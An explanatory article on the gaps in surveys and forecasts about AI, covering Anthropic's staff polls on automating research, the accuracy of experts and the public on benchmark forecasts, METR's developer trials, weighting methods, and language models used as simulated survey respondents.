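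Surveys can't include companies that don't exist yet. Yotzov and colleagues point out that AI may create jobs at such companies, and that they did not ask executives about indirect effects, such as extra spending by people whose incomes rise. Their estimate of about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries is therefore the expected change at existing companies, not a forecast of total employment.

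### Staff at an AI company

Employees of AI developers know about unreleased models and use them in their own work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has polled some of its staff before releases to find out whether a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only" researcher at the company. If it could, the company's safety policy required stronger precautions. Anthropic published the poll results in system cards, its reports on tests of new models.

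| Model | Staff polled | How Anthropic chose them | Those who thought it could replace a junior researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | Researchers who had used early versions | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | Mostly from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Included general research and infrastructure staff | 2 at once, 3 more within three months |
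| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | Not stated | 1 at once, 4 gave a 50% chance within three months |

Anthropic's polls began as a minor source of evidence, with a short section in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* alongside several automated tests. Claude Opus 4.5 scored roughly at the level where the automated tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 18 heavy users. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. Anthropic decided in advance to treat the survey as evidence that the model was below the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought it could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity increase was less than threefold. Up to eight participants could therefore have said it could replace a junior researcher without changing the result.

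For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the poll became the main basis for the decision. Anthropic also surveyed a wider sample, because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, though it recognised that people who rarely use a model cannot easily judge it. Although the model was newer, the average estimated productivity gain fell from 220% to 152%, while the median stayed at 100%. Anthropic attributed the lower estimates to the wider sample. The comparison suggests that a few very enthusiastic users had raised the earlier average.

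Five of the 16 participants first said that Opus 4.6 could already replace a junior researcher or probably would within three months. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers. It concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model would qualify. Anthropic had some reason to ask again, because several of the five had given answers elsewhere that were inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. But some of the other 11 might also have misunderstood the question, and Anthropic did not ask them to clarify their answers.

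METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models' abilities, examined the poll in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so at most 15 of the 16 had said the model fell short. The lowest option on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who saw a 45% chance and someone who saw none ticked the same box. Staff also read on the form that the survey was a main input to ruling the threshold in or out, and its questions covered capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought that this wording and the selective follow-up might have made the model look less capable, though it saw no sign of strong pressure on the five.

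METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, months after release, that the model had automated any such field. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk. Even if 16 people drawn at random from a large staff all say no, as many as 17% of the staff could still say yes.

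For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 18 people, five of whom gave answers similar to those of the five it had called back about Opus 4.6. It called no one back this time, although it suspected that doing so would have reduced the number of positive answers. Instead, it relied mainly on its daily experience of using the model, as judged by the official responsible for its safety policy, to conclude that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, according to its report on that model.

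A minority of positive answers is hard to interpret because the participants do different work. If five people say yes, they may have misread the question, or a model may be able to do the junior jobs in their teams but not in others. Anthropic said it would expect a model that crossed the threshold to get many positive answers across most or all of its research areas. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether a model can replace junior researchers in general, but it would take more than 16 or 18 participants to find out in which areas this would happen first. Anthropic could find this out more easily than most organisers of expert surveys because it has a complete list of its technical staff. It could draw a random sample from every team and ask everyone in it the same follow-up questions.

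## Would a broader sample have forecast AI better?

To find out whether researchers, executives, workers or the public are right about AI, someone has to compare their forecasts with events. Nobody can do this yet for most of the forecasts policymakers care about.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score suits yes-or-no questions, but many LEAP questions ask for a number. Panellists give a low, a middle and a high estimate. They should set the low estimate so that they see a 25% chance of the true figure falling below it, and the high estimate so that they see a 25% chance of the true figure exceeding it. Murphy and colleagues describe a scoring method that penalises each point of error in the low estimate three times as heavily when the result falls below it as when the result is above it. The penalties are reversed for the high estimate. Forecasters can therefore expect the best score if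 they report what they actually believe.

Long-range forecasts are harder to score because their outcomes are years away, and even then the scores may do little to show who forecast better. AI Impacts' 2024 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2042, and a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Forecasts for earlier dates don't help much either. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, they will score 0.01, and a sceptic who said 1% will score 0.0001. Both scores are close to perfect, so the difference would be very weak evidence that the sceptic understood AI better.

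It is unclear which forecast to score, because the answer depends on how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023, respondents who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

For questions without reliable outcome data, Murphy and colleagues plan to use the panel's own estimates on the closing date instead. They may also score people on some future questions by comparing their answers with other panellists'. Both methods are practical, but neither can reveal a mistake that the whole panel shares. If the panel lacks call centre managers when it makes a forecast, it will probably still lack them when it judges the outcome.

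The best available evidence therefore comes from short-range forecasts, mostly of scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems.

### Experts and the public on FrontierMath

In mid-2025, LEAP's experts and members of the public forecast the best score an AI model would achieve on FrontierMath, the set of hard mathematics problems. The best score at the time was 19%.

| Best score by the end of | Median expert | Median member of the public |
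|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% |
| 2030 | 75% | 50% |

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which covers a different survey with a question on the same benchmark, reports that the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Both the experts and the public had forecast too low, the public more so. The score was just below the median expert's high estimate of 41% and well above the public's 35%. Under LEAP's scoring method, the experts' median estimates receive a total penalty of about 9 and the public's about 16. Averaging the two groups' middle forecasts would have given 29%, slightly worse than the experts' forecast alone.

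Some of the rise may have come from a change in the test. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it allowed models ten times as much text per problem from November 2025. Months earlier, one LEAP panellist had suggested that existing models might already score well over 30% with enough computing power.

For the end of 2030, 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90%, which Murphy and colleagues call saturation. Three-quarters of the public expected 70% or less. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. This result seems to support the optimistic minority of experts, more than four years before the forecast date.

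However, LEAP's question covers only Tiers 1 to 3. A model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems can presumably solve most of these easier ones, but errors in the problem set could still lower its score. Under the question's terms, if Epoch AI changes the problems, the institute will try to have models tested on the original set from April 2025. Epoch AI reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that in June 2026 it corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five others. If more than 30 of the original 300 problems had wrong answers on file, even a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored below 90%.

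Some of the corrections may only have clarified the wording, so a score of 90% may still be possible on the original set. But the institute could record that AI had not saturated the benchmark even though it had mastered the mathematics. Either way, AI has progressed faster than both groups' median forecasts, and the public's median underestimated it by more.

### An unrepresentative group that did well

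The other survey came from the AI Digest, a newsletter and website. Its organisers recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through the newsletter and social media. Most were early in their careers. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Critics of the AI Impacts surveys fear that those surveys rely on this kind of sample.

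Yet their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. This may be partly because the best published score was 24% around the time they answered, while LEAP's panellists saw a starting figure of 19%.

The group was less accurate on some other questions. It expected a score of 88% on a test of fixing software problems, but the result was 80.9%. It expected 62% on a test of cybersecurity skills, but the result was 82%. Even people who expected human-level AI within a few years underestimated how much customers would spend on AI. The group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

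But the forecasters overestimated public concern. The median forecaster thought 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. A sample with more people from outside the field might have avoided this mistake, although nobody asked such a sample.

Within the group, people who gave later dates for HLMI were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. Being unusually worried or excited about AI's distant future evidently did not stop people from making good forecasts for the following year.

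### LEAP's experts on coding

The forecasts of LEAP's experts fell behind much faster on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from such results that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

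A reader replied that the relevant set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. Earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though no single model had solved more than one. The experts' forecast for 2026 was still too low, since the question can't now resolve below 33%, but so few problems are weak evidence of how far AI's general ability had jumped.

The institute also wrote that it looked forward to identifying its most accurate forecasters. Comparing the scores of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists would directly test whether a mixed panel forecasts better. The scores may differ little, because the four groups gave similar forecasts in LEAP's first three surveys. If all four forecast roughly 14% and the answer is 33%, their errors will be about the same.

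### Experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared two groups that should have different strengths: superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Between June and October 2022, the institute brought together 169 participants, who made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute analysed the 38 of the 172 questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025.

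The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

| AI achievement | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
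| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups thought each of these results was unlikely, but the experts came closer every time. The four results are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because they all depended on rapid progress in language models. Anyone who expected that progress would have done better on all of them.

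The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

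In all six cases the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. This fits Tichy's finding that insiders are more optimistic about their own field. Their optimism made their forecasts more accurate when the technology advanced quickly and less accurate when it stalled. An organiser who doesn't yet know how fast a technology will advance therefore can't use the experts' optimism as a reason to include or exclude them.

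Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times that difference.

The institute also sampled educated members of the public, whose accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median tournament participant, or roughly at the third percentile. A group this inaccurate can still improve an average if it errs in the opposite direction from the experts, but on FrontierMath the public erred in the same direction and by more.

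This evidence does not show that experts or superforecasters are especially good in absolute terms. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. Even the combined forecasts did not clearly beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

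The tournament also tested whether accurate short-range forecasters hold particular views about long-term risks. If the most accurate people had all given extinction a very low probability, there would be some reason to trust low estimates. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy and views on any of the long-term risks, so the scores can't show whether AI Impacts' median risk of 5% or 10% is too high.

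A somewhat better test will come in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### Benchmark forecasts and AI Impacts' milestones

Superforecasters also did worse than AI experts in a comparison that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, both groups underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, the superforecasters by a wider margin. In the second year the machine-learning researchers improved, but the superforecasters again expected too little progress.

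The crowd on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, produced some of the best forecasts. This is probably the most encouraging result for people who want broader samples, because nobody had to publish a paper or win a tournament to take part. But people who forecast AI benchmarks in their spare time are not typical of AI users, and they are even less typical of the public.

AI Impacts' surveys also contain many dated forecasts, since respondents estimate when AI will be able to do each of 39 tasks. In 2023, respondents gave several of these tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, including fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further for a particular purpose) without human help.

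AI could probably fine-tune a language model by the end of 2025. A model had by then scored 1.13 on RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of human experts. Fine-tuning an older language model is one of the benchmark's seven research problems, but the score averages only five of them, so it doesn't prove that the model could do this one. Early success also wouldn't prove the survey respondents wrong, because they gave this milestone a 50% chance by 2028, which allows for success in 2025. To test whether they were too cautious, we would need to check whether far more than half of a large set of milestones were reached by the dates by which respondents had given them a 50% chance.

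"Feasible" means that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to, so feasibility is difficult to judge from what labs have built. If no lab has built a payment website entirely with AI, perhaps AI can't do it, or perhaps no lab was interested.

Comparing one survey with the next does not reliably show whether the 2016 respondents were too optimistic. The newer surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks on the 2016 list, but AI Impacts asked about future years and kept all the old tasks, including any that AI had already managed. If the 2016 respondents expected AI to manage a task in 2020 and it did, the 2023 survey would still give that task a later date.

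### People forecasting their own work

Users and workers might forecast best when the question concerns their own jobs. Superforecasters are one test of this, since forecasting is their own work. In early 2026, they expected faster progress in automated forecasting than any other LEAP group did. Their median forecast was that AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, by 2028.

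Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the institute's summary gave a misleading picture of the full report, though the company sells superforecasters' services. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports that by July 2026 the institute had announced that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on the benchmark. Although a tie falls short of a win for AI, the superforecasters' date no longer looks far-fetched.

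Software developers predicted AI's effect on their work much less accurately in a trial by METR. According to Fortune, 16 experienced developers did real tasks on open-source projects between February and June 2025. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer).

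Outside experts did even worse. METR also asked economists and machine-learning specialists, who expected AI to cut the time by 39% and 38% respectively. The specialists were wrong by 57 percentage points and the developers by 43. Giving these two groups equal weight would have produced a forecast of a 31% cut, which was wrong by 50 points. Adding users would have made the specialists' forecast more accurate, but it would still have predicted that AI would save time when it actually added time, because every group had expected a saving.

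The developers had just done the work and still mistakenly thought AI had saved them time, which is the more worrying result for anyone who plans to survey users. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* attributes the slowdown to time spent correcting errors, steering the AI and waiting for it. People may not notice such losses when each one is small. The trial covered only 16 people using the tools of early 2025, so it can't show how much AI helps developers now.

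### The developers who stayed away

METR tried to find out with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

METR (2026) warns that these figures are unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing. More developers declined to take part, saying they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse. METR still collected data from all 57 developers, so The Next Web overstates the case when it reports that METR could not repeat the study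 because developers refused.

The missing tasks probably make AI look less useful than it is. One participant described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two with it. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that each take ten hours without AI and nine with it. If the developer submits only the nine, AI saves 10% of the time. If the developer submits all ten, AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 83, a saving of almost 25%.

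Some developers were also less likely to finish an assigned task if METR did not allow them to use AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If they mostly abandoned the tasks that would have taken longest, the average time without AI would look too short, which would again understate AI's benefit.

This argument relies on developers knowing which tasks AI helps them with most. They could know this even if they overestimate AI's overall benefit, as developers in the first trial did. METR therefore has good reason to think that its estimates are too low and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it does not know by how much and treats its data as very weak evidence on the size of the change. Developers who stayed away may report large gains, but their reports could be as unreliable as those in the first trial.

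### Forecasts of adoption

None of these comparisons scored forecasts by the people who decide whether an organisation will use AI. They tested forecasts of benchmark scores, climate technology or time spent on a task, where a hospital manager or finance director has no obvious advantage. The AI Digest's revenue question came closest to measuring adoption, and its forecasters missed by almost half. Companies about to buy AI services might have done better because they knew their own budgets, but they might also have missed the demand from everyone else.

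Yotzov and colleagues asked executives for forecasts up to about the end of 2028, so researchers can eventually compare them with what happens. But AI specialists did not answer the same questions, so even very accurate forecasts from the executives would not show that executives forecast better than specialists.

LEAP's question on driverless cars could have provided a fairer and earlier test. The median expert expected them to provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with 5% for the public and 2% for superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues estimated the share at 0.27% in late 2024. If the institute had also asked managers of ride-hailing fleets and the officials who issue their permits, it could begin to find out in 2028 whether they knew something the other three groups did not.

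## How can a survey find, include or correct for missing groups?

Organisers can deal with missing groups when planning a survey, recruiting participants and analysing the answers. The early remedies matter most, because no analysis can recover the answers of people nobody asked. Few studies have tested these remedies directly, so the case for several of them rests on reasoning and arithmetic.

### Deciding whom to ask about what

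The easiest remedy is to write down the decision the survey will inform and the target population before looking for respondents. The ministry of agriculture would then have noticed that its list of published authors contained no orchard staff.

The next step is to match roles to questions, since few people know about every aspect of a technology. For a survey on AI, the plan might look like this:

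| Question | People to ask |
|---|---|
| What will the best systems be able to do in 2030? | Developers, researchers, forecasters with a scored record |
| How many hospitals will use them by then? | Hospital managers, suppliers, regulators |
| How do they fail in daily use? | Users, and the staff who correct the errors |
| What should public money pay for? | All of these, and the people affected |

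A World Health Organization study of food-borne disease divided its questions in a similar way. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the organisers set up separate panels for each region to cover germs that cause diarrhoea, but global panels to cover hazards such as lead. Experts could also choose which regions and hazards they answered questions about.

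Matching questions to groups means that each question gets fewer answers. It can also rest on mistaken assumptions about which group knows more. For example, no one has tested whether deployers forecast adoption better than AI researchers do. Organisers can guard against such mistakes by asking every group a few questions whose answers can be checked early.

### Finding people

A quota sets how many people in each role will answer. LEAP's separate lists and Austria's three categories worked similarly. Quotas make comparisons between groups possible, but some groups are much harder to recruit than others. At LEAP's recruitment rates, an organiser who wanted 50 people from each group would need a list of about 460 policy specialists and 1,430 industry staff.

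As in Austria, a quota for companies does not ensure that any of them are new. The ministry could require that at least 15 of 50 company employees work for firms less than five years old, but each extra condition lengthens the search.

Organisers can combine several sampling frames to find people whom any single list would miss. The ministry could use a growers' association's membership list, robot suppliers' customer lists and the official farm register. The lists should come from independent sources, since three lists of conference speakers would mostly repeat the same names.

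The overlap between two lists also gives a rough idea of how many people are on neither. Suppose the growers' association knows of 260 people with experience of the robots, the suppliers know of 150, and 60 people are on both lists. The association knows of 40% of the people on the suppliers' list. If it also knows of 40% of everyone with experience of the robots, there are 260/0.4 = 650 such people. The two lists contain 350 different names, so about 300 people are missing from both. This assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. People from large orchards are probably on both lists, in which case the real number of missing people is higher.

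Overlap also makes people on both lists more likely to be selected. If the ministry invites a random fifth of each list, someone on both has a 36% chance of an invitation, compared with 20% for someone on only one. Staff can correct this by removing duplicates before they draw names, or by giving people on both lists less weight.

Paying respondents may help most in reaching people whose employers will not give them time off for a survey. The same sum attracts some groups more than others, so organisers could randomise payments, as Grace suggested for the AI Impacts surveys, to test how payment affects the answers.

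### Letting people nominate themselves

A survey that lets people nominate themselves can reach those who are not on any list. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers about research with human participants. Anyone who described their own work as relevant could take part. This broad rule was meant to include independent researchers, policy staff who do not publish and people who feel excluded by narrow definitions of AI safety.

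Even so, 71% of the respondents worked or studied at universities and 19% worked for non-profits. Only seven people came from companies and two from governments.

Bo and colleagues' recruitment methods probably explain much of this. They mainly contacted people who had attended the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and who met a minimum standard, such as one published paper or a senior post. They also posted on social media and searched Google Scholar for people who had written influential papers. All these routes favour people who publish or who follow those who do, and a broad entry rule does little for people who never hear about the survey. Bo and colleagues did not pay respondents, reasoning that experts wanted to contribute to the field, but the lack of payment may have put off people with less interest in the subject.

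Open invitations also leave the response rate unknown and allow campaigns like the one in the Dutch book prize vote. Impostors may reply too. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed had to recruit several times for another study because scammers kept answering. Bo and colleagues checked professional email addresses where they could and excluded anyone who failed both attention checks.

Organisers can limit the bias from volunteers by recording how each person came to the survey and comparing volunteers' answers with those of invited respondents. They can also follow Urban and von Hippel's approach by letting a more representative sample rank the topics that volunteers propose. A campaign's supporters could then add a topic to the list without being able to vote it to the top.

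### Reporting groups before pooling them

An overall average can hide differences between groups. Bo and colleagues asked how far uncertainty about methods had kept people from doing research with human participants, on a scale from 0 to 4. The overall average was 1.6. Sociotechnical researchers, who study how people and AI systems interact, averaged 0.87, while the technical, governance and normative (mostly philosophy) groups averaged between 1.8 and 1.9. A funder who saw only the overall average might offer the same training to everyone.

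Bo and colleagues left the ten normative researchers out of their statistical tests because the group was small, but still published its average ratings. This is a good compromise because readers can see what the group said without mistaking ten answers for firm evidence.

Pooling experts' answers can produce an answer that nobody gave. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts, one 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1 and the other 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Combining the probabilities themselves is better because it keeps both possibilities in the result.

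### What weighting costs

Suppose the ministry improves its recruitment and gets 100 estimates of the number of years until picking robots are good enough for ordinary orchards. Within each group, the estimates have a standard deviation of 6 years.

| Group | Share of population | Answers | Mean answer | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 20% | 60 | 10 years | 0.02 |
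| Robot companies | 15% | 30 | 8 years | 0.03 |
| Orchards | 65% | 10 | 20 years | 1.52 |

The plain average of the 100 answers is 10.4 years. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives 0.20 × 10 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.65 × 20 = 16.2 years.

The weighted figure is less precise. Each group's contribution to the figure's variance is its squared share times the variance of its answers, divided by its number of answers. For orchards, this is 0.65² × 36/10 = 1.52. The three contributions add up to 1.57, so the standard error is 1.25 years, compared with 0.6 without weights. The 100 answers are only as precise as about 23 equally weighted ones. An orchard worker's answer counts 19.5 times as much as a researcher's. If one of the ten orchard workers had said 40 years instead of 20, the result would have risen by 1.3 years.

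Weighting is worth the loss of precision here, because the unweighted average is almost six years too low if the group means are right. If researchers and companies agreed, weighting would reduce the expected error whenever orchard staff differed from them by more than about two years. With a smaller difference, it would mostly add noise.

Recruiting more people from the small group is better still. Adding 30 orchard workers would cut the standard error from 1.25 to 0.66 years, whereas adding 30 researchers would leave it at 1.25. But all these calculations assume that the ten orchard workers are a random sample of orchard staff. If they all manage large estates, weighting will magnify whatever is unusual about those estates.

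If no orchard workers answer the survey, there are no answers to multiply by 65%. Software may rescale the other two groups' weights to add up to 100%, which gives 9.1 years, a figure for only 35% of the population. Or the ministry may put robot companies and orchards into one category called "industry", so that 30 company employees stand in for both. This gives 8.4 years, which is further from 16.2 than the unweighted average was. The mistake is easy to miss because a table would show "industry" at its correct 80%.

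When a survey is used to set priorities, population shares are only one reasonable basis for the weights. Choosing a basis is a value judgement about whose needs count most, so the people accountable for the decision should make it, preferably before they see the results. Analysts can help by publishing the ranking under each set of weights. If the same topic comes first in every ranking, the decision-makers do not need to settle which weights to use.

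### Choosing experts by test scores

Roger Cooke's classical model gives weight to experts who have shown that they can judge uncertain quantities, whether or not they represent anyone. The experts answer test questions, usually about ten, whose answers the organisers know or soon will know. For instance, *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* describes how an independent facilitator scored experts on past changes in food prices and used the scores to weight their forecasts of future changes.

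For each question, an expert typically gives a low, a middle and a high figure, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Nane and Cooke (2024) explain in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* that the expert's weight depends on the product of two scores. The accuracy score is the probability that someone whose stated probabilities were correct would miss by at least as much through bad luck. The second score is higher for narrower ranges.

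The accuracy score separates experts sharply. Suppose two experts each give ranges for ten questions. For the first expert, one true value falls below the range, four fall in its lower part, four in its upper part and one above it, which gives a score of 0.83. For the second, the matching counts are three, two, two and three, which gives a score of about 0.002. If their ranges are equally narrow, the second expert gets less than 1/400 of the first expert's weight.

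Cooke and colleagues analysed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They used about 80% of each study's questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, but the team judged success by the model's own score, which is open to objection. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out a further weakness in an earlier result, in which the model beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. The same questions were used both to set the weights and to test them.

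Another comparison by Cooke and colleagues uses ordinary forecast errors, although it seems to reuse the questions that set the weights. Averaging the experts' middle figures produced errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted panel, and 1.46 times as large as those of an equally weighted panel whose full probabilities the researchers had combined. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were and including that uncertainty when pooling their answers. Weighting experts by their test scores reduced the typical error by only about another 12%.

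Ten questions are not many for comparing experts' calibration. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that it would take 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts. Nane and Cooke accept that the test detects only large differences, but say that differences between experts are usually large. Cooke and colleagues support this claim by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. The real experts differed from each other far more than the members of the shuffled panels did, so the differences were not just luck.

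The model can also concentrate weight on very few people, because it lets organisers exclude low scorers and choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score. In simulations with eight experts, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that optimising the cut-off left almost all the weight with one or two of them and brought little or no improvement on new questions. Weighting without the optimised cut-off reduced the panel's error score by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights.

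The model can help missing groups because it weights experts by their scores on test questions rather than by reputation. Cooke writes in Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. A foreman who judges uncertainty well could therefore receive more weight than a professor, but only if the organisers invite the foreman and write suitable test questions. Questions about AI benchmarks would favour developers, and questions about hospital purchases would favour managers. Good questions take time to write, and success on them may not carry over to forecasts for 2040. Like any record of accuracy, the scores also do not help in setting priorities.

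### Filling gaps with simulated respondents

Some researchers propose using language models, the systems behind chatbots, to play the people who are missing. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) do this for storylines about Germany's energy transition. One language model plays five experts, who agree on 15 factors, such as public acceptance and the role of hydrogen, and on how each affects the others. A computer then generates 10,000 possible paths to 2050. The same language model plays ten stakeholders, including industry, consumers and labour, who choose one path. It then plays three experts, who turn that path into numbers for energy models.

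Ross and Ross say that simulating a panel takes days instead of months, at "near-zero marginal cost", and could help regions that can't afford expert panels. They also publish more than 250,000 words of simulated discussion, so readers can trace each choice. But their paper, which is not peer-reviewed, does not compare the results with those of a human panel. Most people could have guessed that the simulated industry representative would want faster grid expansion and that the one for civil society would care about public acceptance. Ross and Ross also chose the ten stakeholders themselves, so a group they overlooked would still be missing.

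Simulated expert panels have had some encouraging results in tests against human experts. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) notes that a three-round human Delphi survey typically takes three to four months. The paper repeated three expert studies with simulated panels of five. In a study of cyberattacks, one model's estimates differed from a human panel's by an average of 5 percentage points, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Agreement was worse for distant or open-ended quantities. In a study of sea-level rise, the simulated panels' medians for 2050 under high warming were about half the human experts' figure.

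*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) reports that a model's answers matched the direction of those from a new panel of sleep experts on 95% of items. Matching the direction is a fairly easy test. In both papers, the models also imitated specialists whose field has a large published literature, while groups missing from surveys often publish very little.

Assigning roles may also add less variety than it appears to. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced five security specialists with five identical "superforecaster" roles, the average estimates changed by no more than 3 points. In another of the studies, switching to a different language model changed first-round answers twice as much as switching roles did. Telling a model to answer as an orchard foreman therefore doesn't ensure that its answers will reflect what foremen know.

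Simulations of ordinary people have done worse. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models against surveys of Americans and of people in 63 countries. It compared each model with a simple table of the most common answer among people with the same age, sex and similar traits. No model predicted individuals better than the best simple method, and on the international survey the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. The models also exaggerated differences between groups two- to fourfold. The more capable models in this test still had both problems, though newer models may do better.

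Results for employees are similar. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian workers and found that the best model did no better than a statistical method without a language model. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in a European survey. The simulated answers were close to what is typical for people with the same traits, but barely followed those of the individual participants. Exaggerated group differences are especially harmful when simulated respondents stand in for a missing group, because a ministry could mistake them for evidence of what that group thinks.

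Simulated respondents therefore should not count as members of a missing group. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) describes standards for checking simulations against human answers that researchers have held back, and for testing whether the agreement extends to new populations. If nobody has surveyed a group, researchers have no answers to check against. Once the ministry has questioned enough growers to validate a simulation, it already has much of the information it wanted.

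Simulations are more useful for testing a questionnaire. Lorenz and Fritz noticed that their simulated experts gave oddly low figures for ransom payments, read the reasoning behind the figures and found that the question was ambiguous. A ministry could find and fix such faults in an afternoon, before sending the questionnaire to real growers, whose patience is limited.

### What a survey report should disclose

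Readers can judge a survey's gaps only if the organisers describe them. A short report should include:

- the decision the survey serves, the target population, and any groups known to be missing
- every list and open invitation used, with the rules for inclusion
- the number of people listed, invited and answering in each group, with volunteers counted separately
- payments, sponsors, and respondents' financial interests in the subject
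- the exact questions, who wrote them, and which groups could add topics
- each group's results, with the number and spread of answers, before any pooling
- the weights, the reason for choosing them, and the results without them
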